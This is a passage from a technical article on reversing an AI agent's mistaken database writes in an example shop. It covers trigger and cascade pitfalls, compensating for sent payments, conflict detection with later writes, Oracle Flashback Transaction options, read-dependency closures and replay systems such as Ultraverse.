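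Returning to normal mode doesn't make PostgreSQL check such rows. In *BUG #18516*, a user disabled the triggers on two tables, inserted a row that referred to a missing database name, and switched the triggers back on, but PostgreSQL didn't check the row. `VALIDATE CONSTRAINT` doesn't help either, because it does nothing if PostgreSQL has already marked the constraint as valid.

A better option for teams that can prepare in advance comes from a reply in the mailing-list thread. The trigger function returns without doing anything when `session_replication_role` is `local`. PostgreSQL treats `local` like the normal setting, so foreign keys and all other triggers still work. Only superusers and accounts with a specific privilege can change the setting, so an ordinary agent account can't use it to bypass the trigger. This is the best method for a trigger that maintains balances, because it needs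 no table lock and leaves the audit triggers on.

### Cascades and subscribers

An undo can delete rows that don't appear in the undo file. Suppose the shipments table has an `ON DELETE CASCADE` rule and the warehouse has already created a shipment for order 504. Deleting the order also deletes the shipment, but the row count check still passes because it counts only the order. The shop should look for child rows before it deletes anything the agent inserted.

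In MySQL 9.7, the cascade can also fire triggers on the child table if an administrator has enabled that option. *WL#17024*, a MySQL design document for the feature, requires these triggers to run for each affected row. A trigger that returns a deleted shipment's items to stock would increase the stock count, although the parcel may already have left.

Undoing T1 to T3 also produces six new change events. A search index needs these events to replace the agent's values. Keeping the undo out of the log, for instance with MySQL's `sql_log_bin`, would leave the index and the replicas with the wrong data.

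Programs that act on each event are harder to handle. Debezium reports the restored order 502 with the code `c`, just like a new order. A program that emails a confirmation for every `c` event would send the customer a second one, and a warehouse program might pack the order again. The label `undo_s42` allows the email program to ignore the undo events while the search index still processes them.

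Undo statements may leave outdated data in a cache. If the shop's application normally clears a customer's cached data when it saves a change, SQL that runs directly in the database bypasses that code. The website could still show customer 7 a credit of 0 until the cached copy expires. Someone should clear the cache for all the affected rows after the undo commits.

### People and systems outside the database

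Even if nobody else writes to the database before the undo, someone may have read it. Customer 7 may have seen a credit of 0 and bought elsewhere. A manager may have exported the figures to a spreadsheet. Neither leaves a row change to reverse. (Later database transactions based on the agent's data are a separate problem.)

In an example from Mraz and colleagues, an agent starts a software deployment through an outside service, and other users may see the result before any later task detects a conflict. The researchers argue that such an effect is reversible only if the system staged it, meaning it held the action back until the task had passed its checks. In their coding example, the system publishes the agents' changes only after combining and testing them.

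The shop can delay emails and payment requests by having the agent write them to a table, from which a separate program sends them after, say, ten minutes. If someone notices a mistake within that time, the undo can cancel them. The sending program and the undo should lock each row before acting on it, so that one can't send a payment while the other cancels it. The delay is inconvenient for password resets but acceptable for most refunds.

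Once a message or payment has gone out, the shop can only compensate:

- A correction email can explain a mistaken cancellation, but the customer has still read the first message. If the agent sent one customer's address to another, nothing can make the recipient forget it.
- A payment provider may let the shop cancel a refund that is still pending. After the customer has received the 60, the shop has to ask for it back or accept the loss.
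- The warehouse can ask the carrier to return a parcel, but it still pays for the shipping.

The database should keep the record of the original event and add a record of the action that compensates for it. If the agent issued a refund and the undo deletes the refund's row, the shop's accounts will overstate its bank balance by the amount of the refund. It's better to keep that row and add another when the customer returns the money.

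Compensation also needs protection against being run twice. If the shop requests a payment and the connection drops before the reply, it can't tell whether the payment went through. Mraz and colleagues point out that a retry is safe only if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Many payment services support this by having the shop send a unique key with each request and reuse that key for every retry.

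### Checks to run after an undo

The shop should run as many checks as possible before it commits the undo, while it can still roll back. Oracle says its `TRANSACTION_BACKOUT` procedure similarly makes its changes and keeps the necessary locks but leaves the commit to the administrator.

**Row counts.** Since PostgreSQL 18, an undo statement can return the old and new values as well as its row count:

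```sql
UPDATE customers SET credit = 100
WHERE id = 7 AND credit = 0
RETURNING old.credit, new.credit;
```

The result should be 0 and 100. A different new value means that a trigger altered the credit before the database stored it.

**Before-images.** A trigger can still change a row after its undo statement has finished, so the shop should compare the rows again at the end. For customer 8, the right value is T1's before-image of 40, not T3's 50:

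```sql
SELECT * FROM (VALUES (7, 100), (8, 40)) AS expected(id, credit)
EXCEPT
SELECT id, credit FROM customers;
```

An empty result means both credits are correct. Similar queries should confirm that order 501 is open, order 502 has all its old values and order 504 no longer exists. The comparison should leave out columns such as `updated_at`, which the undo changes on purpose.

Oracle can compare a table with its earlier contents using an `AS OF` query and `MINUS`, as long as it still has the undo data. The comparison must run in both directions, because `MINUS` returns only the rows in the first query that are missing from the second. A timestamp can be off by up to three seconds, so it's better to use Oracle's system change number (SCN) for the moment just before T1.

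**Constraints.** If the undo ran with foreign keys off, the shop has to look for broken references itself:

```sql
SELECT s.id, s.order_id
FROM shipments s LEFT JOIN orders o ON o.id = s.order_id
WHERE s.order_id IS NOT NULL AND o.id IS NULL;
```

This lists shipments whose order doesn't exist. Dropping the foreign key and adding it again also makes PostgreSQL check every row, but that takes longer and blocks other writers.

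**Business totals.** The three customers' credits added up to 150 before the agent started and should do so again. After T3 they came to only 100. Two errors can cancel out in a grand total, so checks for each customer are more useful. This query would find the incorrect balance of 50:

```sql
SELECT b.customer_id, b.total, COALESCE(SUM(o.total), 0) AS actual
FROM balances b LEFT JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = b.customer_id
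GROUP BY b.customer_id, b.total
HAVING b.total <> COALESCE(SUM(o.total), 0);
```

A few checks have to wait until after the commit. The shop should look up the five rows in its search index and on its replicas. A physical replica, or standby, may lag briefly. PostgreSQL 19 added a `WAIT FOR LSN` command that makes a session on a standby wait until the server has replayed the log up to a given position (PostgreSQL, 2026). If the shop uses the position just after the undo's commit, it can't mistake this lag for a failed repair. For refunds, the shop should compare its records with the payment provider's, because only the provider's records show whether the money has moved.

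## Rows that others have changed since

By the time the shop's owner notices the agent's mistakes, the clerk has changed one of the same rows. T1 cut customer 7's credit from 100 to 0, and T4 added 20. An undo program could write any of these statements:

```sql
-- plain inverse
UPDATE customers SET credit = 100 WHERE id = 7;

-- guarded inverse
UPDATE customers SET credit = 100 WHERE id = 7 AND credit = 0;

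-- inverse of the difference
UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + 100 WHERE id = 7;
```

The plain inverse sets the credit to 100, which erases the clerk's 20. The guarded inverse changes nothing because the credit is 20 instead of 0. This reveals a write conflict, meaning that someone else has changed the row since the agent did. The third statement adds back the 100 that the agent removed, which brings the credit to 120.

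The right result depends on why the clerk changed the credit:

| The clerk's reason | Correct credit | Statement that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus that was due anyway | 120 | Inverse of the difference |
| A first step towards replacing the missing credit | 100 | Plain inverse |
| A new balance of 20 agreed with the customer, whatever the old one was | 20 | None |

T4's change event shows 0 becoming 20 in all three cases, and the SQL text gives only a hint about which one occurred. `credit = credit + 20` suggests an addition, but `credit = 20` may also come from one. Many applications load a value into a form and save the result, so a clerk may have added 20 to a displayed 0. A generator should therefore write guarded statements by default and use the other two kinds only when someone knows why the value changed.

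A guard compares values, so it misses later changes that return a row to the value the agent wrote. Suppose the agent cancels order 501, a clerk notices and reopens it, and then the customer phones to cancel it. The status is "cancelled" again, so the guard passes and the undo reopens an order the customer cancelled. Searching the stream for later events on the same row catches this.

Comparing version numbers also detects later changes. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents editing the same files. Each write must name the version the agent last read. If the file has changed since, the system rejects the write and returns the current text with a list of the differences. An undo tool should report conflicts in similar detail, giving the values before and after the agent's write, the current value, and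 the later transaction and who made it.

### When adding the difference works

Let *x* be the original value, *f* the agent's change and *g* the later one. The database now contains *g*(*f*(*x*)), and the shop wants *g*(*x*), the value without the agent's change. Applying the inverse of *f* produces the right value if the two changes have the same result in either order:

*f*<sup>−1</sup>(*g*(*f*(*x*))) = *f*<sup>−1</sup>(*f*(*g*(*x*))) = *g*(*x*)

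Additions and subtractions meet this condition. T1 set the credit to 0 rather than subtracting 100, but the program can use the before-image and after-image to treat the write as a subtraction.

Adding back the difference doesn't work if a percentage change has been applied since. If an agent takes 40 from a credit of 100 and a 10% bonus then raises the remaining 60 to 66, adding back the 40 gives 106, but the customer would have had 110 without the agent's change. Text and statuses have no difference to add back. In *CoAgent*, a paper about agents that share data, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the order of operations matters in most business logic.

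DoltHub's *Revert Now Supports Conflict Resolution* (2026) gives a restaurant example using Dolt, the company's SQL database with Git-like version control. An employee mistakenly cuts the price of beer permanently from $8 to $6, and the manager later raises it to $7 because ingredients cost more. When someone reverts the employee's change, Dolt reports a conflict. DoltHub resolves it by adding the manager's $1 increase to the original $8, which gives $9, but says the right choice depends on the application. If the manager had meant to raise prices by a sixth, the beer should cost $9.33.

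Reversing a difference can also break a limit. The agent raised customer 8's credit from 40 to 90. If the customer then spent 70, 20 would remain, and taking back the agent's 50 would leave −30. A database rule against negative credit would reject the undo, and the shop would have to collect the 30 or write it off.

### Reused keys and missing or dependent rows

Some conflicts involve rows that the agent never touched. T2 deleted order 502. If an import has since created a different order with that number, the INSERT that restores the old one violates the primary key. Oracle's manual describes a similar case in which a later transaction reuses a deleted employee's number for a new employee. Other unique columns cause the same problem. For example, a new customer may have registered with an email address that the agent removed from another account.

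Foreign keys can block an undo whether it deletes a row or restores one. T6's shipment can block the deletion of order 504, and restoring order 502 would fail if a clerk had deleted customer 8 in the meantime.

The shop may decide to keep order 504 because the parcel has already left. In that case it should ask customer 8 before restoring order 502, or the warehouse may send a second parcel.

### Oracle's Flashback Transaction

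Oracle's Flashback Transaction feature detects these conflicts itself. An administrator starts it with the `TRANSACTION_BACKOUT` procedure, here with made-up transaction numbers for T1 to T3:

```sql
DECLARE
  ids SYS.XID_ARRAY := SYS.XID_ARRAY(
    HEXTORAW('0A00010022030000'),
    HEXTORAW('0A00020023030000'),
    HEXTORAW('0A00030024030000'));
BEGIN
  DBMS_FLASHBACK.TRANSACTION_BACKOUT(
    numtxns => 3,
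    xids    => ids,
    options => DBMS_FLASHBACK.NOCASCADE,
    scnhint => 10093300);
END;
/
```

The last parameter is a position in Oracle's log before the start of T1. Oracle reads the log from there to find transactions that depend on the selected ones. A later transaction counts as dependent if it changed the same row, reused a deleted primary key, or set a foreign key that refers to a value the earlier transaction changed. Oracle then runs the undo SQL in reverse commit order, unless the chosen option stops it.

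According to Oracle's *DBMS_FLASHBACK*, the procedure's locks prevent new dependencies from forming until the administrator commits or rolls back. During that time, a view described in Oracle's *V$FLASHBACK_TXN_GRAPH* shows the order of reversal, the undo statements that conflict and the type of each conflict. An administrator who commits and later regrets it can restore the original changes by backing out the undo transaction.

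Four options control what happens to dependent transactions. In the shop, T4 depends on T1 because both changed customer 7, and T6 depends on T2 because its shipment refers to order 504. Applied to T1 to T3, Oracle's documented rules give these results:

| Option | Undone | Kept | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| `NOCASCADE` (default) | Nothing | All seven transactions | The whole request, because other transactions depend on the agent's |
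| `NOCASCADE_FORCE` | Nothing, because the undo fails | All seven transactions | The deletion of order 504, which the shipment still needs |
| `NONCONFLICT_ONLY` | Customer 8 returns to 40, order 501 to open, and order 502 reappears | Customer 7's credit of 20, order 504, and T4 to T7 | The agent's changes to customer 7 and order 504 |
| `CASCADE` | T1, T2 and T3, and also T4 and T6 | The refund (T5) and customer 9's credit (T7) | Nothing |

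Without the shipment, `NOCASCADE_FORCE` would act like the plain inverse and set customer 7's credit to 100.

`NONCONFLICT_ONLY` can split a transaction. For example, T2 replaced order 502 with order 504, so restoring 502 without removing 504 leaves customer 8 with both orders. Oracle warns that the option breaks the all-or-nothing property of the original transactions and expects the user to correct the data afterwards.

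`CASCADE` can remove a lot of legitimate work. In the shop, it would delete the clerk's 20 and the record of a parcel that may be on its way. It also reverses whole transactions. In an example from the tutorial *Backing Out Transactions with Flashback*, one transaction updates two rows, and a later one updates one of those rows and two unrelated ones. Backing out the earlier transaction with `CASCADE` reverses all three of the later transaction's updates.

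`NOCASCADE` is a sensible first choice because it either completes the undo or reports a dependent transaction without changing anything. `CASCADE` is suitable only if every dependent transaction was also a mistake.

### What Flashback Transaction requires

Oracle must already be archiving its redo logs and adding primary keys to them through supplemental logging. Detecting foreign key dependencies requires a further level of logging, which Oracle says may not be worth the slowdown in databases with very many foreign keys. Without that logging, Oracle would not detect T6, and even `CASCADE` could fail at order 504.

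The administrator needs permission to run the package, the `SELECT ANY TRANSACTION` privilege, and flashback, read and write access to the tables. Czuprynski (2008), in *Oracle Database 11g*, also advises starting soon after the mistake, because Oracle then has less of the log to read. He shows that Oracle's web console can display the undo SQL before the administrator approves it.

Several restrictions could rule the feature out for the shop. It doesn't support tables with large text or binary columns (CLOB or BLOB), so the shop couldn't use it on a customers table with a `profile` column of either type. It can't reverse schema changes. Oracle also doesn't offer it in Autonomous AI Database, its self-managing cloud service.

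Oracle's *ORA-54500 to ORA-56978* lists the errors an administrator may encounter, including these:

| Error | Cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| ORA-55504 | Another transaction conflicts under `NOCASCADE` | Examine the conflict, then consider another option |
| ORA-55505 | Someone changed an affected table's structure after the point where Oracle began reading the log | Select only transactions that committed after that change |
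| ORA-55506 | A transaction made a change for which Oracle logged no undo, such as a direct-load insert | Repair the data another way |
| ORA-55509 | A selected or dependent transaction was still open after a minute | Wait for it to finish and try again |
| ORA-55510 | Oracle couldn't start reading the log, for example because another LogMiner session was running | End the other session or correct the settings |
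| ORA-55511 | The undo SQL violated a constraint | Use `CASCADE` or `NONCONFLICT_ONLY`, or add supplemental logging |

The advice about supplemental logging comes from Oracle's *OCI-55511*. It helps only with future mistakes, because Flashback Transaction can't work across a stretch of the log that lacks the supplemental data.

### A three-way comparison for other databases

On PostgreSQL or MySQL, an undo program can detect conflicts by comparing each row's before-image, after-image and current version, preferably column by column. Suppose a clerk corrected order 501's total from 60 to 65 after the agent cancelled the order. A check on the whole row would report a conflict, while a column-level comparison sets the status back to "open" and keeps the new total.

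Dolt merges rows cell by cell. In an example from DoltHub's *Cell-level Three-way Merge in Dolt* (2020), one side changes a state's population and the other changes its capital, and the merged row contains both changes. If both sides change the same column to different values, Dolt prompts the user to resolve the conflict.

An undo program could use these rules:

```text
lock the agent's rows and wait for the stream to catch up

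for each row the agent changed:
  first = before-image of the agent's first change
  last  = after-image of the agent's last change
  now   = the current row
  later = other writers' changes since the agent's first change

  if first and last are the same: skip the row

  if first is "no row":                  (the agent inserted it)
    if now = last, later is empty
       and no other row refers to it:    plan DELETE
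    else:                                report a conflict

  else if last is "no row":              (the agent deleted it)
    if later is empty, its keys are free
       and its parent rows exist:        plan INSERT of first
    else:                                report a conflict

  else if now is "no row":               report a conflict

  else for each column where first and last differ:
    if now = last and nothing in later
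       changed this column:              plan to restore first
    else if later has only approved
       additions to this column:         plan to subtract the sum of

the agent's own differences
    else:                                report a conflict

if there are conflicts: release the locks and show them
else: run the plan in an order that satisfies the foreign keys
```

The program subtracts the agent's own differences because someone else may have changed the row between two of the agent's writes. Suppose the agent raises a credit from 40 to 50, a bonus program adds 10, and the agent then raises it from 60 to 100. The agent added 10 and 40, so subtracting 50 from 100 leaves the correct credit of 50. Restoring the first before-image would give 40 and lose the bonus.

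"Approved additions" come from programs that the shop has listed in advance, such as the one that pays the monthly bonus. The clerk isn't on the list, so the program reports customer 7:

| Row | Before the agent | After the agent | Now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 7 | Credit 100 | Credit 0 | Credit 20 | Conflict with T4 |
| Customer 8 | Credit 40 | Credit 90 | Credit 90 | Set credit to 40 |
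| Order 501 | Open | Cancelled | Cancelled | Set status to open |
| Order 502 | Customer 8, open, total 25 | No row | No row | Insert the old row |
| Order 504 | No row | Customer 8, open, total 35 | Unchanged, but with a shipment | Conflict with T6 |

The comparison reports no conflict for order 501, because the refund job only read that row and wrote its refund elsewhere.

The program should treat columns that depend on each other, such as the parts of an address, as one value. If an agent changes a customer's street and someone later corrects the postcode to match, restoring only the street produces an address that doesn't exist.

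In PostgreSQL, locking order 504 with `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` also prevents anyone from adding another shipment for it during the undo. The program shouldn't hold these locks while a person thinks about a conflict. It can release them and later run the chosen repair with a new guard, based on the value that person saw:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET credit = 120 WHERE id = 7 AND credit = 20;
```

### Who should settle the conflicts?

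A fixed rule is quick but can give the wrong answer every time. "The latest write wins" would leave customer 7 with 20, which is correct for only one of the clerk's three possible reasons. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) criticizes this rule for following the newest timestamp regardless of the evidence. The paper proposes scoring the evidence for each of two conflicting claims and making no decision when the scores are close. An undo tool also needs to be able to leave a conflict undecided.

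AI agents could also settle conflicts by considering what each change was for. Mraz and colleagues leave open when a system should roll back and when an agent should repair the data. Lyu and colleagues tested a related idea on agents that were still working. Their system, CoAgent, notifies an agent when another has changed something it read, and the agent decides whether its own work needs correcting. In one test, an agent had copied a faulty software version into a new deployment just before another agent fixed the original. Once notified, the first agent replaced only the faulty version and kept the rest of its work. It finished the repair 6.4 seconds after the other agent's fix, compared with about 29 seconds under a system that made the agent start again.

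Ten pairs of conflicting tasks ran ten times each with DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model. In five of the 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a change mattered to its task. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly.

These are good results, but we can learn little from them about customer 7. The researchers built the conflicting pairs by hand, and each agent still had its task and history available. The agents judged whether something they had read was out of date. When two writes landed in the wrong order, CoAgent used inverses prepared in advance, without calling the model. When a session commits, CoAgent also deletes the data those inverses need. An agent that investigates the shop's database the next morning has a harder job, because the clerk's reason may not be written down anywhere.

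Diversion, a version-control product for files, can use AI to resolve conflicts that arise when a user reverts a change. It completes the merge only if the AI resolves every conflict, and otherwise leaves the merge open for a person. For a database, the AI should have even less freedom, because a wrong balance can look as plausible as a right one. An agent with read-only access could collect the tool calls, later events and any support messages, and propose a repair for each conflict. Someone who knows the business should then approve each repair.

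If there are thousands of conflicts, the reviewer can group them by the program or person that made the later change. If 3,000 of them come from the same monthly bonus of 20, the reviewer can settle them all with one decision to reverse the difference the agent made. The reviewer still needs to phone the clerk about the clerk's change to customer 7.

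## Later transactions that used the agent's data

The refund for order 501 is harder to find than the clerk's correction. The clerk and the agent changed the same row, so comparing row versions reveals the conflict. But T5 inserted the refund into the refunds table, which the agent never touched. The job created the refund only because it read order 501's status as cancelled, which the agent had set in T3. This is a read dependency, meaning that a later transaction used data the agent had written.

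| Transaction | Row it read | Row it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| T4 (clerk) | Customer 7 | Customer 7 |
| T5 (refund job) | Order 501 | Refund for order 501 |
| T6 (warehouse) | Order 504 | Shipment for order 504 |
| T7 (another user) | Customer 9 | Customer 9 |

A change stream contains only the right-hand column, so it can't show the link between T3 and T5 by itself. A person could guess the link here because the refund's row includes the order number, but other programs leave no such clue. Suppose a purchasing program counts the open orders every night and buys packaging for them. Its row in the purchases table contains only a quantity and a date, which don't identify the orders the agent changed.

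Read dependencies build up over time, so they are easy to miss in tests. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran 22 scripted mistakes on four relational databases. The vendors' minimum backup setup undid every loss of protected rows. But they attempted recovery immediately after each mistake and repeated some of the trials after ten minutes. If a mistake isn't found until the next morning, a night of scheduled jobs may have read the agent's data.

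### Dependent and suspect transactions

Ammann, Jajodia and Liu, whose 2002 paper also gives the formula for undo transactions, define a read dependency precisely. A transaction *T<sub>j</sub>* is "dependent upon" *T<sub>i</sub>* if there is a data item *x* for which three things are true:

1. *T<sub>j</sub>* reads *x* after *T<sub>i</sub>* has updated it.
2. *T<sub>i</sub>* does not abort before *T<sub>j</sub>* reads *x*.
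3. If any other transaction updates *x* in between, it aborts before *T<sub>j</sub>* reads *x*.

*T<sub>j</sub>* depends on *T<sub>i</sub>* if it read a value that *T<sub>i</sub>* wrote. *T<sub>i</sub>* "affects" *T<sub>j</sub>* if a chain of these dependencies links *T<sub>j</sub>* back to *T<sub>i</sub>*. A good transaction is suspect if a bad one affects it.

A transaction can depend on another indirectly, through a third. T3 raised customer 8's credit from the 50 that T1 had written, so T3 depends on T1. T5 read the order status that T3 had written, so T5 depends on T3. T1 therefore affects T5, although T5 never read a row that T1 changed.

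The simpler repair procedure runs while nobody is using the database. It reads the log forwards from the first bad transaction and lists every bad or suspect one. It then reads the log backwards and undoes every listed transaction. In the shop, it would undo T6, T5, T4, T3, T2 and T1, and leave T7 alone. Somebody then has to re-enter the good work that was undone.

### Repairing a database that people are using

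Ammann, Jajodia and Liu also describe a repair that runs alongside new transactions. This is harder because a new transaction may read a damaged row before the repair program reaches it, then write the damage into another row. The program must therefore keep reading the log as it grows. It restores each damaged row to its last good value, and transactions that read the row after that are no longer suspect. The repair is complete only when every known damaged row is clean and no transaction still running or waiting in the log can have spread the damage further.

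The alternative is to block some transactions for a while. *Design and Evaluation of A Data Partitioning-Based Intrusion Management Architecture* (Felemban, Javed and colleagues, 2018) describes PIMS, a PostgreSQL prototype that divides the rows into partitions, keeping rows that the same transactions use together where possible. After an alarm, PIMS briefly stops new transactions in the affected partitions and works out which rows are damaged. It then reopens the undamaged rows and undoes the bad and affected transactions. Finally, it reruns the affected transactions in their original order so their valid changes aren't lost.

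PIMS also prevents damage from spreading between partitions. When a transaction updates a row that several partitions share, PIMS locks the row for 1.5 times as long as an attack normally takes to detect. In one experiment, detection took 100 milliseconds, so the lock would last 150 milliseconds. If the shop usually discovers an agent's mistakes after ten hours, the same rule would lock these rows for fifteen hours. This locking therefore needs automatic detection and doesn't help with errors that people discover.

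While the shop looks for dependent transactions, the simplest approach is to stop the refund job, the warehouse program and any other agents. Clerks can keep serving customers whose records the agent never touched.

### Lomet's closure, applied to T1 to T7

*Recovery from “Bad” User Transactions* (Lomet, Vagena and Barga, 2006) describes a similar search implemented in Immortal DB, a research system inside Microsoft's SQL Server that keeps old versions of rows. The search starts with everything the bad transaction wrote and adds the writes of each later transaction that read something in the set. The result is a closure, a set that no further transaction can enlarge.

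Someone must first identify the bad transaction, a task Lomet and colleagues leave to a person who knows the application. In the shop, the session label `s42` identifies all three bad transactions. The agent's own account would be a poor substitute for the label. Kaya and colleagues tested live agents running mostly small open-weight models. After at least a fifth of the damaging trials, the agent's report was missing or useless, usually because the agent had reached its turn limit before writing one.

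With three bad transactions, the procedure is:

```text
bad = every row version that T1, T2 or T3 wrote

for each later transaction T, in commit order:
  if T read anything in bad:
    mark T
    add everything T wrote to bad
```

One pass is enough because a transaction can read other transactions' writes only after they commit. By the time the program reaches a transaction's commit, it has already classified everything that transaction read.

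| Transaction | What it read from the set | Result | Added to the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | Customer 7, credit 0 | Marked | Customer 7, credit 20 |
| T5 | Order 501, cancelled | Marked | Refund of 60 |
| T6 | Order 504 | Marked | Shipment for order 504 |
| T7 | Nothing | Saved | Nothing |

Immortal DB then hides the bad versions from ordinary queries, which return the last good version instead. Customer 7 has a credit of 100 again, customer 9 keeps the 30, and the refund and the shipment disappear. Oracle's `CASCADE` option would have left the refund in place, because it checks for shared rows and keys but not for reads.

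The hidden versions stay on disk, so an auditor could still examine them with a suitable query. The database is offline while Immortal DB marks them.

### Why the procedure marks the clerk's 20

T4 is in the closure because Lomet and colleagues assume that every update also reads the row it changes. SQL Server's log doesn't show whether an update used the old value. The statement `credit = credit + 20` uses it, while `credit = 20` doesn't, though the clerk may have seen the 0 on the screen before typing. Assuming a read is cautious and also saves space, since the log already contains the updates.

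But if the customer was due the 20 as a bonus anyway, T4 needed no correction, and the right balance is 120. Reversing the closure returns the balance to 100 and removes the bonus. The closure shows that T4 used the agent's data, but not whether T4 would have acted differently without it.

The shop should therefore treat the marked transactions as a list to check. Deleting them all automatically makes more sense after a break-in, when removing every trace of the attack may matter more than keeping a few bonuses.

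### Ranges and missing rows

A read log also has to cover rows that a transaction should have found but didn't. The purchasing program looked for all open orders after T2 had deleted order 502, so it would miss that order and buy too little packaging. A log of only the rows it found would not show that the purchase depended on T2's deletion. Database researchers call a missing row like this a phantom.

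Lomet and colleagues solve this by recording the range that each query searched. The deleted order falls within the range of the purchasing program's query, so the closure marks the purchase. Ranges also keep the log short, because a query that reads a million rows needs only one entry.

The disadvantage is that a wide range can mark transactions that the agent's data didn't affect. T7 is not marked because it read only customer 9. If the user's program had searched the whole customers table for people with a credit below 50, its range would have included customer 7, and the closure would have marked T7 too. That might be right, since customer 7 was in the results because the agent had set the credit to 0. But the closure would also mark T7 if the program had then ignored customer 7.

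### What it costs to know who read what

Lomet and colleagues collect a transaction's reads in memory and write them to the log in one record just before the transaction commits. They skip transactions that only read, since those can't put bad data into the database. They also leave out rows that the transaction updated. They expect logging reads to be a very small part of the total logging overhead, because business transactions typically read little beyond what they update. This is plausible, but they report no measurements.

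Felemban and colleagues measured the effect of a read log and found that it added 30% to response times. Throughput did not fall, because the server still kept up with incoming transactions. Their log is heavier than Lomet's because it stores each row's identity and its old and new values in a database table. The test used simple transfers between 100,000 accounts in a single table. A lighter log might add less than 30%, but neither paper supports an exact estimate.

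Ammann, Jajodia and Liu propose working out the reads in advance. A developer studies each type of transaction and writes down which rows it reads for given inputs. They did this offline for transactions from standard database benchmarks. The repair program can then derive the reads of a past transaction from its type and inputs, without a read log. For the shop, such an analysis might look like this:

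| Program | What it writes | What it must have read |
|---|---|---|
| Refund job | A refund for order *n* | The status and total of order *n* |
| Warehouse program | A shipment for order *n* | All open orders, including order *n* |
| Clerk's screen | A customer's credit | That customer's row |
| Purchasing program | A packaging purchase | All open orders |

This table, combined with the change stream and its writer labels, is enough to find T5. The stream shows a new refund for order 501 with the refund job's label, and the table shows that the job must have read that order's status. For a company with a few dozen well-understood programs, the table is the best place to start because it adds no overhead to ordinary transactions.

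A method that requires listing queries in advance doesn't work for an agent that writes its own SQL. If other agents use the database, the shop should save their SELECT statements and the results in the tool-call records. An audit log is a weaker alternative because it normally contains only the SQL text. To see which rows a query returned, the shop would have to rerun it on a copy of the database as it was at the time.

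### Is every reader of bad data bad?

Lomet and colleagues treat all of a transaction's updates as invalid if it reads any bad data, including updates it made before that read. Their reason is that a transaction is guaranteed to take the database from one consistent state to another only if it runs in full. This rule is sensible when the database has no information about the application, but it's often wrong about individual transactions.

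The link between T1 and T5 shows why. T3 read customer 8's credit, which T1 had changed, and happened to cancel order 501 in the same transaction. If only T1 had been a mistake, the closure would still have marked T3 and the refund, although neither the cancellation nor the refund depended on customer 8's credit.

A transaction can also read a row that contains a wrong value without the error affecting its decision or calculation. Suppose customer 8 buys something for 30 on credit after T3. The shop's program checks that the credit is at least 30, finds 90, and approves the purchase. It would have made the same decision with the correct credit of 40. Similarly, a program might read order 501's total to compute a tax. T3 changed only the order's status, so the total is correct. Recording reads by column would remove the false link between T3 and the tax calculation, but not the one between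 T3 and the purchase.

False links matter most when many transactions share a row. If the shop keeps the day's sales total in a single row, every sale updates that row. T2's replacement order changes the total, the next sale reads and updates it, and the closure marks that sale and every later one that day. The shop should leave such totals out of the search and recompute them from the orders afterwards.

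Lyu and colleagues base CoAgent, their system for concurrent agents, on the observation that most overlaps of this kind are harmless. Agents read far more than they use, for example by searching an entire code repository. If another agent then adds a line to a log file that the first agent has scanned, the first agent's plan doesn't depend on that line. Marking every reader would therefore flag much of the agents' good work.

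### Compensation that is correct by its meaning

If undoing every dependent transaction removes too much, the shop needs another criterion for a correct repair. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) defines when a compensating transaction is correct, with the aim of cancelling a transaction without also cancelling everything that depended on it. The sagas discussed earlier use compensating transactions.

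Let *T* be the bad transaction, *CT* its compensating transaction and dep(*T*) the transactions that depend on *T*. Let *X* be the history in which all of these ran, and *Y* a history containing only dep(*T*). Both begin in the same database state *S*. The compensation is sound if

*X*(*S*) = *Y*(*S*)

The database must end up as if the dependent transactions had run and the bad one hadn't. Simply undoing the dependent transactions would remove their effects, which need to remain.

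For customer 7, adding back the 100 passes this test if T4 was an addition. The actual history with the 100 added back gives 100 − 100 + 20 + 100 = 120, the same result as T4 alone would have given (100 + 20 = 120).

The refund fails the test because the refund job, on its own, would have found order 501 open and paid nothing. If the shop sets the order back to "open" but leaves the refund in place, the database is in a state that T5 alone could not have produced. Deleting the refund's row makes the two database states equal, but the customer still has the money.

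Korth, Levy and Silberschatz therefore allow weaker forms of soundness, in which the two final states need only be related in a way the application accepts. The shop could accept an open order with a recorded refund if the customer owes 60 on delivery. Or it could leave the order cancelled if customer 7 agrees, which would make the refund correct. A generator can't choose between these options, because neither rule is in the data.

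In a similar example from Lomet and colleagues, a mistaken withdrawal makes an account's balance negative, and the bank charges a penalty. The bank should then credit the penalty as well as correct the withdrawal. Lomet and colleagues concede that such compensating entries may work better than trying to make the hidden data valid again.

### Removing a transaction from the past and replaying the rest

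The state that the dependent transactions would have produced on their own is something a computer can try to calculate. It returns to the moment before the mistake, leaves the mistake out and runs the later transactions again. Doing this for the whole database can take days. Ko, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Ultraverse*, describe a system that replays only what the removed statement could have influenced. It works in five steps:

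1. During normal operation, Ultraverse reads the SQL log and records which columns each query reads and writes. If a procedure contains a condition, it counts both branches, because it can't predict which one a replay will take.
2. When someone wants to remove a query, Ultraverse finds the later queries that read or wrote the same columns, then the queries that depend on those, and so on.
3. It removes queries from this list if they concern unrelated rows. In a bank, for example, it groups queries by customer. Customers who have exchanged money end up in the same group.
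4. It rolls back the necessary tables in a temporary copy of the database and replays the remaining queries there, in parallel where they don't conflict. Functions such as the current time or a random number return the same values as they did originally.
5. It briefly locks the real database and copies the changed tables into it.

In one of the paper's examples, an attacker sends $100 from Alice's account to Bob's. Charlie then opens an account, and the bank produces Alice's monthly statement. Removing the transfer requires replaying the statement but not the opening of Charlie's account, because Charlie has had no dealings with Alice or Bob.

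Ultraverse can also stop a replay early. It stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of each changed table after every query. Suppose Alice chose air miles as her reward and later switched to shopping vouchers. If someone removes the first choice, the table is the same as in the original run once the replay reaches the switch. The hashes match, so the rest of the replay is unnecessary. This handles harmless readers well because it compares results instead of assuming that every reader produced a wrong one.

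Ko and colleagues tested Ultraverse with MariaDB on histories of up to a billion transactions:

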